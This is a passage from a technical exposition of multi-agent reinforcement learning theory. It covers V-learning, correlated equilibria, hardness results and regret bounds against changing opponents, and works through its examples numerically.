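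They generated two zero-sum games with random rewards and transitions. One had three states, three actions per player and three steps, and the other had six of each. They trained every method for 50,000 episodes, froze the resulting policy, and trained a new exploiter against it for 30,000 episodes with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. They also trained an exploiter the same way against an exact equilibrium policy. The table gives the exploiter's reward.

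| Frozen policy | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with alternating best responses | 0.74 | 1.37 |
| Fictitious self-play (responds to the average of past policies) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| PSRO (responds to an equilibrium mix of past policies) | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Nash DQN | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Nash DQN with exploiter | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Exact equilibrium | 0.26 | 0.04 |

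The game values that Ding and colleagues report imply that a perfect exploiter would earn 0.29 against the equilibrium policy in the smaller game and 0.13 in the larger. Their exploiter earned only 0.26 and 0.04, so these entries understate exploitability, and the others probably do too. The methods differ clearly in the larger game, but in the smaller one PSRO and Nash DQN are only 0.04 apart. That difference could be chance, because rewards vary by about 1 from episode to episode, which gives an average over the 1,000 test episodes an error of about 0.03.

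They also tested the methods on six video games, where nobody can compute the equilibrium. These games are symmetric, so a best response to any policy earns at least 0. Against Nash DQN, the exploiters averaged below 0 in four of the six games, with an average of about −75 in Boxing. Ding and colleagues read these scores as evidence that the policies are hard to exploit, but the scores also show that the exploiters were far from a best response, so how much a better one could gain is unknown. Training the exploiters five times longer gave mostly similar results, except in Double Dunk.

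The same experiment shows why ordinary matches are a poor substitute for this kind of test. Some policies trained by self-play in Boxing learned to hide in a corner of the ring. That can work against an average opponent that never finds them, but an exploiter soon learned to reach the corner and won heavily.

Published simulations of the decentralised methods often track quantities other than how much each player could gain by deviating. For example, Sayin and colleagues ran their decentralised Q-learning 20 times on a zero-sum game with five states and three actions, and plotted the sum of the two players' value estimates. This sum should approach zero, but it shows only whether the players agree about what the game is worth.

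The tests of stage-based V-learning by Mao and colleagues scored only the rewards of the current policy. One of their games, GoodState, has two states, two actions per player and ten steps, and they trained for 50,000 episodes. The bound for an error of 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, would be 400,000 episodes before constants and logarithms, so the policy settled much sooner than the bound guarantees. Reward is a reasonable score in GoodState because both players receive the same reward, so if they earn nearly as much as a central controller could, neither can gain much by deviating. It would be useless as a score in a zero-sum game, where a player can earn the minimax value with a policy that is easy to exploit.

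## Games with several players and unopposed payoffs

The proof that V-learning's duality gap shrinks assumes that the two players' rewards always add up to the same total. Few situations with several players have this property. Two sellers can both lose from a price war, and two drivers who reach a crossing together both want to avoid a crash. Such games are called general-sum. V-learning runs in them unchanged, but the players have to aim for a different kind of equilibrium.

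### From Nash to correlated equilibria

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two-player general-sum matrix games. Mao and Başar (2021) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* that this is also true for zero-sum matrix games with more than two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, an enormous set of points forms one-way paths, and the task is to find another endpoint given the start of one path. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would make every problem in the class solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption written PPAD ≠ P.

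*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites a lower bound for one-step games in which each player has two actions and payoffs contain no noise. Any algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players, so more computing power would also not be enough.

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria avoid both problems. In a matrix game, a player's expected gain from a deviation is the sum of the gains at each joint action, weighted by the probability that the mediator chooses that action. The equilibrium conditions are therefore linear inequalities in these probabilities, which a linear program can solve. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players' choices to be independent, and that condition is not linear.

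Independent learning also leads to a CCE. Suppose the players repeat a matrix game and each has low external regret. A mediator then picks one past round at random and has each player use its mixed strategy from that round. A player who ignores the mediator and always plays one action gains, in expectation, at most its average regret, so the resulting distribution of play is an approximate CCE. V-learning extends this argument to games with several states, and its resampled output policy takes the mediator's role.

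### A traffic light from a shared seed

Two drivers meet at a crossing, and each can go or wait. A driver who waits earns 1/2. A driver who goes earns 1 if the other waits and 0 if both go. Suppose driver 1 went and driver 2 waited in three-quarters of the recorded rounds, and they did the reverse in the rest. The drivers replay the record, either by drawing one round together or by each drawing a round independently.

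| | Driver 1 earns | Driver 2 earns | Driver 1's best by ignoring the record | Driver 2's best by ignoring the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared draw | 7/8 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Separate draws | 11/16 | 7/16 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

If the drivers share a draw, the record works like a traffic light that favours driver 1, and neither driver gains by ignoring it. If they draw separately, both go in 3/16 of the games, and each driver could earn 1/16 more by always playing one action.

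A driver's best payoff from ignoring the record depends only on how often the other driver goes, so it is the same in both rows. Separate draws lower the drivers' payoffs from following the record. In a two-player zero-sum game, separate draws cannot lower both players' payoffs, because the total is fixed. The duality gap is therefore the same with or without a shared draw, so two opponents can draw independently.

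Jin and colleagues achieve the shared draw by giving the players a single random seed before they start to play the output policy. Each player runs the resampling procedure on its own record, using random numbers from the seed. Because the states are public, all players have the same visit counts, so with the same seed they pick the same past visit at every step. They do not need to communicate again, and training needs no seed. The players' records together take storage of order HSK times the sum of their numbers of available actions, whereas writing out a joint policy takes a probability for every joint action at every state and step.

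A player who can read the seed may be able to exploit it. A CCE protects against a player who commits to its own policy without using the seed, and a CE protects against one who also knows its recommended action. But a player who reads the seed can work out which past visit the group is replaying. If it is an early visit, at which driver 1 still went only one time in five, driver 2 would earn 4/5 by going, even if the recorded action was to wait, which earns 1/2. So if the players do not trust one another, the software that holds the seed should give each player only an action.

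### Counting episodes

Jin and colleagues prove that if every player runs V-learning with FTRL, the joint output policy is an ε-approximate CCE after order H⁵SA/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. S is the total number of states, and A is the largest number of actions any player has. The bound is the same as for Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games.

Half of the proof carries over from the analysis of training. Each player's stored value is still an upper bound on what it could earn by deviating, even though the other players now share their random draws, because the bandit bound holds however the losses are generated. The other half can't rely on the players' rewards cancelling, so it uses the lower estimates mentioned earlier, which are lower bounds on what the output policy earns. The upper and lower estimates differ by a sum of bonuses, which shrinks as before.

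The bound depends on the number of players, m, only through the logarithm ι = log(mHSAK/δ). Going from two players to a thousand adds about 6 to ι, which was about 20 in the two-step example. The bound for the model-based method mentioned earlier contains the product of all the action counts, and is smaller only if H exceeds S times the product of the other players' action counts. With two players, ten actions each and 100 states, episodes would have to be longer than 1,000 steps.

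Three groups reached results of this kind independently in 2021.

| Paper | Episodes for a CCE | Episodes for a CE |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵SA/ε² | H⁵SA²/ε² |
| Song and colleagues | H⁵SA/ε² | H⁶SA²/ε² |
| Mao and Başar | H⁶SA/ε² | no result |

These theorems don't determine which equilibrium the players reach. At the crossing, a record of play in which driver 1 always goes is also a CCE, and it gives driver 2 a reward of 1/2 every time. A designer who cares about total reward or fairness has to check the output for those properties.

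Song and colleagues also show that players can still learn a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games. In these games, when one player changes policy, a single function of the joint policy, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's own value. The simplest case is a game in which everyone receives the same reward. In each round of the algorithm, each player learns a near-best response while the others keep their policies fixed, and then one player who gains by switching does so. Every switch raises the potential by about ε, so the number of rounds is at most of order Φ/ε, where Φ is the largest value the potential can take. Each round takes about H³S(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε² episodes, for a total of order ΦH³S(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε³. No player needs to see another's actions, but the players have to take turns learning.

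### Correlated equilibria and swap regret

Zero external regret does not guarantee a CE. Over a long record of draws from the rock-paper-scissors mediator, no fixed sign would have earned more than 0, so external regret is zero. But a player would have earned 1/2 per game by replacing every rock with scissors, every scissors with paper and every paper with rock. Swap regret measures this loss by comparing the player's record with the best rule of the form "whenever I played a, play φ(a) instead".

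In a one-shot game with two actions per player, CCEs and CEs are the same, because replacing 0 with 1 whenever the mediator recommends 0 amounts to always playing 1. The traffic light is therefore both. With three or more actions, a CE is the safer target if players can see their recommendations and then disobey them, as they always can when they run their own copy of the output policy.

To find a CE, each player swaps its bandit algorithm for one with low weighted swap regret and leaves the rest of V-learning as it is. One construction, which Mu and colleagues use in their own variant, keeps a separate bandit algorithm for each action. Copy a answers the question of what to play on the occasions when the player would have played a. With two actions, suppose copy 0 recommends action 0 with probability 0.9 and copy 1 recommends it with probability 0.3. The player looks for a probability p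 of playing 0 that the copies reproduce:

p = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75

The learner picks copy 0 with probability 0.75 and copy 1 otherwise, plays the action that copy draws, and updates only that copy. Overall it plays action 0 three times in four, so it picks each copy as often as it plays the corresponding action. If replacing action a with another would have helped, copy a would have large external regret.

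The extra factor A in the number of episodes comes from running A copies of the bandit algorithm. Over T rounds, each copy handles about T/A rounds and has regret of order √(A × T/A) = √T. The total regret is therefore of order A√T, which is √A times the √(AT) of a single bandit algorithm. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the regret, so it increases by a factor of A.

The bonus must also grow, and Jin and colleagues increase it from c√(H³Aι/t) in the CCE version to cA√(H³ι/t). With ten actions, the new bonus is about 3.2 times as large and takes ten times as many visits to fall to the same level. If a designer changes the bandit but keeps the old bonus, the upper-bound property is lost, and the log may not show this.

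### Why no algorithm finds a stationary equilibrium quickly

The output of V-learning depends on the whole training record. In a discounted game, a stationary joint policy, with one distribution over joint actions per state, would be far more convenient. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, show that finding even an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard with two players and a fixed discount factor.

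The games used to prove hardness are turn-based, so only one player's action matters in each state. A mediator can correlate the two players' recommendations at a state, but one of them has no effect, so independent policies with the same probabilities produce the same play. Every stationary CCE therefore amounts to a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find. This version of the result concerns policies where no player can gain by deviating at any state. If this only has to hold from the start of the game, hardness at a constant error depends on a further conjecture, "PCP for PPAD", which roughly states that satisfying most of the constraints in a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as satisfying all of them.

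Finding an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-complete even without turn-taking, when the players have simultaneous actions to correlate. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows this for games with two actions per player in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions.

Policies that also depend on the step avoid this problem. If the players know the game, they can find a CCE for the last step, use its values as payoffs for the step before, and work backwards, solving one linear program per state and step. A stationary policy has no last step to start from. Its action probabilities determine the state values, which in turn determine whether those probabilities are an equilibrium.

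Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm, SPoCMAR, that learns a step-dependent Markov CCE in an unknown game. Its running time and number of episodes are polynomial in all the parameters, and the number of episodes does not grow exponentially with the number of players. In a discounted game with rewards scaled by 1 − γ, the policy covers the first log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps and is arbitrary afterwards. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 that is about 23 steps, so the policy needs 23 tables instead of one. Unlike V-learning, SPoCMAR needs shared randomness during training.

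### Why V-learning's training policies can have high regret

In matrix games, when every player has low regret, the record of play is itself an approximate equilibrium. If V-learning's training policies had low regret in the same sense, the players could replay whole past episodes instead of resampling at each state. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, by Foster, Golowich and Kakade, shows that this kind of low regret is computationally hard to achieve. The lower bound for a single learner relied on an opponent with a hidden code, but these results hold when every player runs the prescribed algorithm, even if one controller runs all the players.

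| What no algorithm can guarantee | Players | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low regret for every player, in polynomial time, with independent Markov policies | 2 | PPAD ≠ P |
| The same with independent policies of any kind | 3 | No randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves every PPAD problem |
| The same in an unknown game, with fewer than 2^Ω(m) episodes and unlimited computing time | m | None |

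The first two results hold even when the designer knows the game. The last is purely statistical and does not apply to a small fixed number of players, because they can estimate the whole game from data.

The proof by Foster and colleagues turns a low-regret sequence into a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game. It uses a stochastic game that repeats the matrix game many times. When the players replay one of K recorded episodes, a deviating player can treat the K recorded policies as forecasts of the opponent's next move, give more weight to those that have predicted well so far, and respond to the weighted forecast. Learning which forecast to trust reduces its total payoff by about log K, which is small if the episode has many more than log K steps. If the deviating player still gains nothing, the recorded policies must have come close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game at some point,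 and an algorithm can search for that point in polynomial time.

V-learning is efficient and plays independent Markov policies during training, so unless PPAD = P, those policies do not have low regret in general. Its output is still a CCE because it does not replay whole episodes. In the two-step zero-sum game, suppose player 1 always played 0 in odd-numbered training episodes and always played 1 in even-numbered ones. Its past actions are then balanced at each state. Replaying a whole episode guarantees player 1 only 3/16, because player 2 can exploit the correlation between the actions at X and G. V-learning draws again at G from the earlier visits there, which are split almost evenly between the two actions whichever episode it drew at X. This removes the correlation and guarantees player 1 about 1/4.

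The proof by Foster and colleagues does not apply here because this output mixes far too many policies for a deviating player to learn within one episode which one it is facing.

### Discounted games without a shared seed

Yorulmaz and colleagues study what players can achieve in general-sum games without sharing a seed or any other signal while they learn. Their algorithm gives low regret against all history-dependent deviations, so the record of whole episodes is a CCE. The guarantee does not extend to CE. The error also shrinks slowly, and after T episodes it is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving it takes about 5 times as many episodes when H = 2 and about 1,300 times as many when H = 10, whereas V-learning needs 4 times as many for any H. Foster and colleagues ruled out polynomial-time algorithms, so an error bound that worsens this quickly with H is consistent with their results.

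Each player runs optimistic mirror descent at every state, with small step sizes early in the episode and larger ones later. A deviation early in the episode changes which states the player reaches later, so the regret at a late state depends on how the other players act earlier. When the early policies change slowly, the late ones have time to adapt. In a two-step game with T = 10,000, the step size for the first step is about a fiftieth of that for the second.

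In a discounted game, the players cut the game off once the remaining discounted rewards are below ε/2, and run the same algorithm on the shortened game. With γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the shortened game has six steps, and the bound on the number of episodes is (C/ε)^6.3 for a constant C. With γ = 0.9, it has 51 steps and the exponent is 51. The bound is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε for any fixed γ, but it is useless in practice when γ is close to 1.

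The rates above also assume "full feedback", where each player learns the exact expected cost of all its own actions at every state after each episode. No player in the hidden-action setting has this information. A second version uses only each player's own trajectory, but it adds two conditions. The players must reach every state with at least some fixed probability whenever all of them explore a little, and they must hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes, coordinated by a common clock, while they estimate the missing costs. The two-step game satisfies the first condition, since G and B each have probability at least 1/4 whatever the players do.

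Yorulmaz and colleagues tested this second version on four small games, using 1,000 blocks of 500 episodes. They measured the largest gain any player could get from a history-dependent deviation, which is the right test for a CCE, and this gain fell in all four games. Exploration was easy because every state occurred with probability at least 0.05, whatever policies the players used.

### Seeing a total or seeing every action

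In some games, players see a total, such as all the electricity that users draw, but not each other's individual actions. Huang, Mu and Chen (2026), in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, use the total only to set the lengths of the stages in stage-based V-learning. They state a bound of order H⁵SA/ε² episodes for a CCE, where S is the largest number of states at any one step. A bound of this order was already known for learning without the total.

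Their stage rule can keep the stages from growing. Each stage is λ(1 + 1/H) times as long as the one before, rounded down, where λ lies between H/(H + 1) and 1 and depends on how much the total fluctuates. The first stage has H visits. With H = 10 and λ = 0.95, the second would have 10.45 visits, which rounds down to 10. Unless the fluctuation reaches its assumed maximum, the stages never grow and the bonus never shrinks. The proof also assumes that a bandit bound holds with high probability in every stage, although the standard version covers only expected regret.

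The later paper by Mu and colleagues fixes both problems, since its stages always grow and it proves a high-probability regret bound for its own bandit algorithm. The order for a CCE remains H⁵SA/ε², and with the copies described above the method finds a CE in order H⁵SA²/ε². The factor of A remains because a player cannot tell from the total where the other actions would have led. If the player could also predict the next state's value to within an error of order 1/√A of the largest possible total, the bound for each stage would no longer grow with √A.

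D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an actor-critic algorithm for discounted games that learns from one unbroken stream of play but requires each player to observe the joint action after every step. Each player also keeps a value for every joint action in every state, so its table grows as the joint Q-table does. The paper's other algorithm, a policy-gradient method, needs only the player's own actions and payoffs. Players hold their policies fixed during each episode. The error falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so reducing it tenfold takes up to 1,000 times as many episodes.

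Both algorithms approach what D'Andrea and Light call a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator draws one set of stationary policies for the whole game, and a player who sees the current state but not the draw cannot gain by choosing a different action now and then returning to the drawn policies. A CCE also rules out gains from deviating at every step. This difference matters in the two-step game when player 1 always plays 0 or always plays 1, with equal probability, and player 2 randomises evenly. Player 2 gains nothing by changing its action only at X or only at G, but it can cut player 1's average from 1/4 to 3/16 by playing 0 at X and 1 at G.

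The two notions nearly coincide when no player has much influence on the next state. D'Andrea and Light prove that if each player's effect on the next state is of order 1/m, as in traffic routing with many drivers, the average joint play is an approximate stationary CCE with an error of the same order. The hardness results do not apply there because they rely on two-player games in which at least one player can strongly influence the next state alone.

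## Playing an opponent who may do anything

Suppose now that only player 1 runs V-learning, while the opponent follows any policy and may change it between episodes. We measure the learner by its Nash-value regret, which is its total shortfall against the minimax value over all K episodes. Since this measures performance during learning, there is no separate policy to extract at the end. With the settings used for self-play, this regret can grow in proportion to K.

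### How the self-play settings fail

Liu and colleagues use a small game to prove this in a paper from November 2026. Each episode has two steps. The learner first chooses among three actions, two of which lead to a safe state and one to a risky state. It earns 1 at every step, except that from some episode onwards the opponent plays an action at the risky state that cuts the reward there to 0. The minimax value is 2, because the learner can always go to the safe state.

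The learner runs stage-based V-learning with the self-play growth factor of 1/H, here 1/2. In the variant that Liu and colleagues analyse, stage lengths round up, so they always grow, and each state has stages of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18 visits and so on. Before the switch every reward is 1, so every stored value stays at its maximum and the bandit algorithm at the start receives a loss of 0 for all three actions. An exponential-weights rule then plays each action a third of the time.

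Now let the opponent switch just as the risky state begins a stage of 315 visits, after 621 earlier ones. The stored value of the risky state stays at 1 until that stage ends, so the bandit algorithm at the start still sees no difference between its actions. The learner goes to the risky state 315 more times and earns nothing there. By then it has played about 2,800 episodes, and its regret is about 0.11 per episode. More training beforehand would not help, because each new stage makes up about a third of all visits so far. For any bandit algorithm and any growth factor η from K^(−1/3) to 1/2, Liu and colleagues prove that some switching time and some choice of risky action give an expected regret of at least ηK/90. With η = 1/2 that is K/180. (Here η is the growth factor of the stages, not the learning rate of the bandit algorithm.)

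The same lag is harmless in self-play because the proof depends only on the sum of the two players' stored values. A lone learner has no second stored value to offset its own.

The analysis of the incremental version has the same weakness. Each target receives weights that add up to 1 + 1/H over all later visits, so the sum of the stored values over K episodes can count each target 1 + 1/H times, although the learner collected the reward only once. In self-play the rewards cancel, and the surplus 1/H multiplies only the excess of the two stored values over H, which shrinks with training. For a lone learner it multiplies the whole value, which can be as large as H. The surplus can therefore reach 1 per step and H per episode, which is the most anyone can earn, so the bound is useless. Tian and colleagues pointed this out in 2021. The useless bound does not prove that the incremental version's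 regret is large, but the risky-state game does prove this for the stage version.

### V-OL: forgetting faster

Tian and colleagues keep the incremental algorithm and make it forget faster. Their version, V-OL (for "online learning"), has an extra parameter G of at least 1, which is unrelated to state G in the two-step game. Its settings are

αₜ = (GH + 1)/(GH + t)

βₜ = c√(GH³Aι/t)

ηₜ = √(GH ln A/(At))

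where ηₜ is the learning rate of the bandit algorithm. With G = 1 these are the self-play settings. With G = 50 and H = 2, the learning rate at the thousandth visit to a state is 101/1,100, or about 0.09, compared with 3/1,002, or 0.003, in self-play. After many visits, the latest 1% of them carry almost two-thirds of the weight.

The weights on a single target now add up to 1 + 1/(GH), so the surplus is at most H/(GH) = 1/G per step, H/G per episode and KH/G in total. Errors can still grow by a factor of 1 + 1/(GH) at each step, but because G ≥ 1, they grow by less than a factor of e over all H steps.

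Forgetting makes the averages noisier, so the bonus has to be √G times as large. The bonuses over the whole run add up as in self-play, now to order √(GH⁵SAιK), where Tian and colleagues take S to be the largest number of states at any one step. Adding a term for the first visits, the regret is at most of order

√(GH⁵SAιK) + KH/G + H²S

The first term grows with G and the second falls. Leaving out ι, they are equal when G^(3/2) = √K/(H^(3/2)√(SA)), that is, when

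G = (K/(SA))^(1/3)/H

At that G, both terms equal H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3), so the regret is of order K^(2/3). This choice requires K ≥ H³SA, since otherwise G would be below 1. For shorter runs, Tian and colleagues set G = K^(1/3), which gives the same rate in K with a larger factor in front.

The two-step game has at most two states per step, and the learner has two actions. With K = 4 million, K/(SA) is one million, its cube root is 100, and G = 100/2 = 50. The table shows the two main terms for this game at other values of G, leaving out constants and logarithms.

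| G | Bonus term √(GH⁵SAK) | Lag term KH/G | Sum per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,600 | 8,000,000 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 71,600 | 800,000 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 506,000 | 16,000 | 0.13 |

The minimax value is 1/4, so even the bound in the best row is large by comparison. Logarithmic factors make it larger. With a failure probability of 0.01, ι is about 22, which would lower the best G to about 18 and raise the sum to about 0.22 per episode before any constant is included. The bound becomes informative slowly, because halving the regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes at this rate, compared with four times at a √K rate.

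V-OL plays its current policy and never resamples from past episodes, so it stores about HSA numbers, while the certified policy needs a record of all K episodes. V-OL has to know K to set G. If K is unknown, the learner can start with a guess, then double it and restart each time it runs out, which multiplies the K^(2/3) term by at most about 2.7.

V-OL's regret bound does not depend on B, the opponent's number of actions. The bound is therefore the same for several opponents as for one, since the learner can treat them as a single opponent who chooses a joint action. This can make V-OL's bound the smaller one even when the learner could see the opponents' actions. Tian and colleagues also adapt optimistic Nash Q-learning to a lone learner who sees those actions, with a regret of order √(H⁵SABK). That bound is smaller than V-OL's only when the number of episodes, K, exceeds about H³SAB³.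 This threshold is 256 episodes in the two-step game, but more than 10¹⁷ in a two-step game with two states per step, ten actions for the learner, and five opponents with ten actions each.

### Adapting to how much the opponent changes

V-OL fixes G in advance for the worst case. If the opponent never changes its policy, the learner faces a single-agent problem, for which external regret of order √K is possible. V-OL still has only the K^(2/3) bound in this case, and only against the minimax value. Liu and colleagues addressed this in their 2026 Conference on Learning Theory paper, which introduced empirical Nash-value regret. They use the stage-based algorithm, which they call epoch V-learning, and let the growth factor η take any value up to 1/H.

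To see what η does, consider one state. Let n be the length of a stage and U the value computed from it. During that stage the learner uses the previous stage's value U′, and so loses about n(U′ − U) by relying on old data. If all stages had the same length, everything but the first and last values would cancel when these losses were added up. Because each stage is 1 + η times as long as the one before, what remains is at most about the sum over stages of η × n × (U − W), where W is the state's value in the empirical Nash benchmark.

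The gap U − W need not shrink, because U reflects how the opponent actually played and W assumes that it made the best use of its past mixes. Liu and colleagues measure this difference with a number C. At each state, ν* is the mixture of the opponent's mixes there that holds the learner to the lowest value. C is the sum, over all steps and episodes, of the total variation distance between the opponent's mix at the visited state and ν* at that state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. With two actions, it is the difference in the probability of action 0. C is at most HK, and it is zero if the opponent never changes its mixes.

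A small η has its own cost. A state goes through about (log K)/η stages, and at the start of each one the bandit algorithm begins again from even randomisation. Adding the cost of these restarts gives a regret of order

ηH³C + H²√(SAK/η)

up to logarithms, where S now counts the states of all steps together. When C = 0, the largest allowed value η = 1/H gives external regret of order √(H⁵SAK). This was the first √K bound for V-learning against a fixed opponent and answered a question that Tian and colleagues had left open. The best possible bound for a single agent is of order H√(SAK). When C is positive, a smaller η balances the two terms, and the regret is of order √K + (CK)^(1/3), ignoring H, S and A. At its largest, C is proportional to K, and the rate is K^(2/3) again.

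C can be misleading when the opponent changes rarely but thoroughly. Suppose that in the two-step game the opponent plays 0 at X with probability 3/4 for the first half of the episodes and with probability 1/4 for the second half, and always randomises evenly at G. The mix ν* at X is then even randomisation, which is 1/4 away from what the opponent did in every episode, so C = K/4. Yet the learner faces only two fixed environments, one after the other. Liu and colleagues therefore use a second measure, L, which is one plus the number of times the opponent switches policy. Here L = 2. Their final bound is of order

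min{√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK)}

The table gives the values of both expressions for K = 4 million, without the factors for H, S and A. In each case the opponent randomises evenly at G.

| Opponent's play at X | C | L | √K + (CK)^(1/3) | √(LK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Switches from 3/4 to 1/4 once, halfway | 1,000,000 | 2 | 17,900 | 2,800 |
| Even, but always 0 in 1,000 scattered episodes | 500 | 2,001 | 3,300 | 89,500 |
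| Alternates between 3/4 and 1/4 every episode | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 17,900 | 4,000,000 |

The learner knows neither C nor L, since it never sees the opponent's policy, but it can compare its expected and actual rewards. While running epoch V-learning, it subtracts the reward received in each episode from the stored value of the start state, and sums these differences over all episodes since the last restart. Against a fixed opponent, this sum stays, with high probability, below a threshold that grows like the square root of the number of episodes. When the sum crosses the threshold, the learner discards everything and starts again.

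The restarts are scheduled in blocks, and block b begins with up to 4^b runs at η = 1/H. Each of these runs ends only if the opponent has switched during it, so L limits how many can end. If they all end, the learner assumes the opponent changes often and does a single longer run with η = 1/(4^b × H), which tolerates a larger C. If this run also fails, the next block allows four times as many runs at η = 1/H, followed by a long run with η four times smaller than in the previous long run. The two parts of a block have regret of the same order, which is why the final bound takes the minimum of the two expressions.

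In the risky-state game, a learner who visits the risky state a third of the time falls short of its stored value by about 1/3 per episode after the switch. The total shortfall crosses a threshold of order √K within order √K episodes, and the learner restarts. Under the fixed schedule, it would have kept losing for a constant fraction of the run.

### Why a fixed schedule cannot reach √K

This still left a worst-case rate of K^(2/3), while the best known lower bound was √K. In the November paper, Liu and colleagues show that a better analysis cannot improve the K^(2/3) rate for epoch V-learning with a fixed η. For every K and every η up to 1/2, there is a game with H = 2 and a few states and actions in which the algorithm's expected Nash-value regret is at least K^(2/3)/192, even though the opponent changes its policy at most once.

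If η is above K^(−1/3), the game is the risky-state game, and the regret of at least ηK/90 exceeds K^(2/3)/90. If η is smaller, the opponent never changes. The learner has three actions at the start, and one of them, unknown to the learner, earns Δ = 1/(48K^(1/3)) less on average than the others. Detecting this gap takes on the order of 1/Δ² visits, but the bandit algorithm discards its data after each stage, and no stage is longer than 4K^(2/3) visits. With K = one million, Δ is 1/4,800, so detection takes on the order of 23 million visits, while a stage has at most 40,000. Averaged over the three possible positions of the worse action, the learner plays that action at least a quarter of the time. The regret is therefore at least K × Δ/4 = K^(2/3)/192, which is 52 for a million episodes. The result matters for how regret grows, but a bound this small has little bearing on runs of practical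 length.

Updating after every visit would not remove the lag. Suppose the learner passes through the same second-step state in each of a million episodes and has only one action there. Its loss (1 minus the reward) is 0 in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in the last 10,000. A plain running average of the losses rises to only 0.01 by the end. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimated losses passed back to the first step add up to about 50, while the actual losses add up to 10,000. In general, if the last K^(2/3) of K episodes are bad, the gap is of order K^(2/3).

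Shorter memory reduces the lag but makes the learner relearn more often. If the learner effectively remembers the last W visits, slow adaptation adds regret of order W, and relearning the same decisions adds regret of order K/√W. The sum is smallest at about W = K^(2/3), where both terms are of order K^(2/3).

The theorem applies only to a fixed growth factor, so it doesn't cover V-OL's incremental update. L is at most 2 in the theorem's games, so the restarting algorithm has regret of order √K in all of them. But the example shows a difficulty common to all these methods. They learn each state's value on its own schedule, and nothing forces those values to agree with the learner's loss over the whole episode.

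### Candidate tables in place of stored values

To get around the difficulty, Liu and colleagues' new algorithm replaces the single stored value with a large, fixed set of candidate tables, each of which predicts the remaining loss at every state from the second step on. Predictions are divided by H, so they lie between 0 and 1, and they are multiples of 1/(HK). One of the tables is therefore very close to the true values of the empirical Nash benchmark. The tables never change, so they cannot become outdated. The learner adjusts only the weight it gives each one.

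For every table v, the learner keeps three kinds of numbers:

- a global weight w(v), the same at all states, which measures its trust in the table as a whole;
- a distribution π(a | s, v) over actions at each state s, which it learns as if the table's predictions were correct;
- a local mixing weight q(v | s), which it recomputes before each episode and which determines how much the table influences play at s.

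At state s, the learner plays action a with probability μ(a | s) = Σᵥ q(v | s) π(a | s, v). After each visited step it scores every table by how well its predictions fit together. Roughly, the score is

q(v | s)/w(v) × (loss/H + v(s′) − v(s))

where s′ is the next state. The bracket is positive if the loss plus the predicted remainder exceeds what the table had predicted at s. The learner estimates the part that depends on the action, loss/H + v(s′), with implicit exploration, as V-learning's bandit algorithm does. The factor q/w makes up for the difference between the weight with which the learner plays a table's policy and the weight with which it keeps trusting the table.

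In the risky-state game, let table A predict a loss of 0 at the risky state, and let table B predict 1/2, the largest possible value once losses are divided by H = 2. After the opponent's switch, a visit to the risky state gives a loss of 1, or 1/2 after dividing. A's bracket there is 1/2 − 0, so the learner immediately loses trust in A at every state. B's bracket is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Meanwhile, B's action distribution at the start has shifted away from the risky state, because B's prediction adds 1/2 to the estimated loss of going there. As trust moves to B, the learner stops going to the risky state.

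The learner updates trust and the action distributions in a single step of online mirror descent, which moves to the point that minimizes the estimated loss plus a penalty for moving far from the current point. The step applies to the products w(v)π(a | s, v), under the constraint that every state shares the same w. The solution is a form of exponential weights. Each π(a | s, v) is multiplied by exp(−λ × score), where λ is the step size, and rescaled to sum to 1. Each w(v) is multiplied by the geometric mean of those rescaling factors over the H states visited, then rescaled. Updating w and π together makes it possible, in the proof, to compare the learner with the best table and the best policy for that table at the same time.

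### Why the mixing weights differ between states

Using the global weights at every state would be simpler, but the learner may then follow different tables at a state from the ones that sent it there. Suppose A and B have equal global weight, A always goes to the risky state, and B never does. The learner reaches the risky state only when it has followed A, which predicted no loss. If it then mixes A and B equally, the average prediction there is 1/4. The scores at the start include a predicted loss of 0 for that state, while the scores at the risky state subtract 1/4, so the total understates the true loss by 1/4 on every such visit. Liu and colleagues call this discrepancy "drift".

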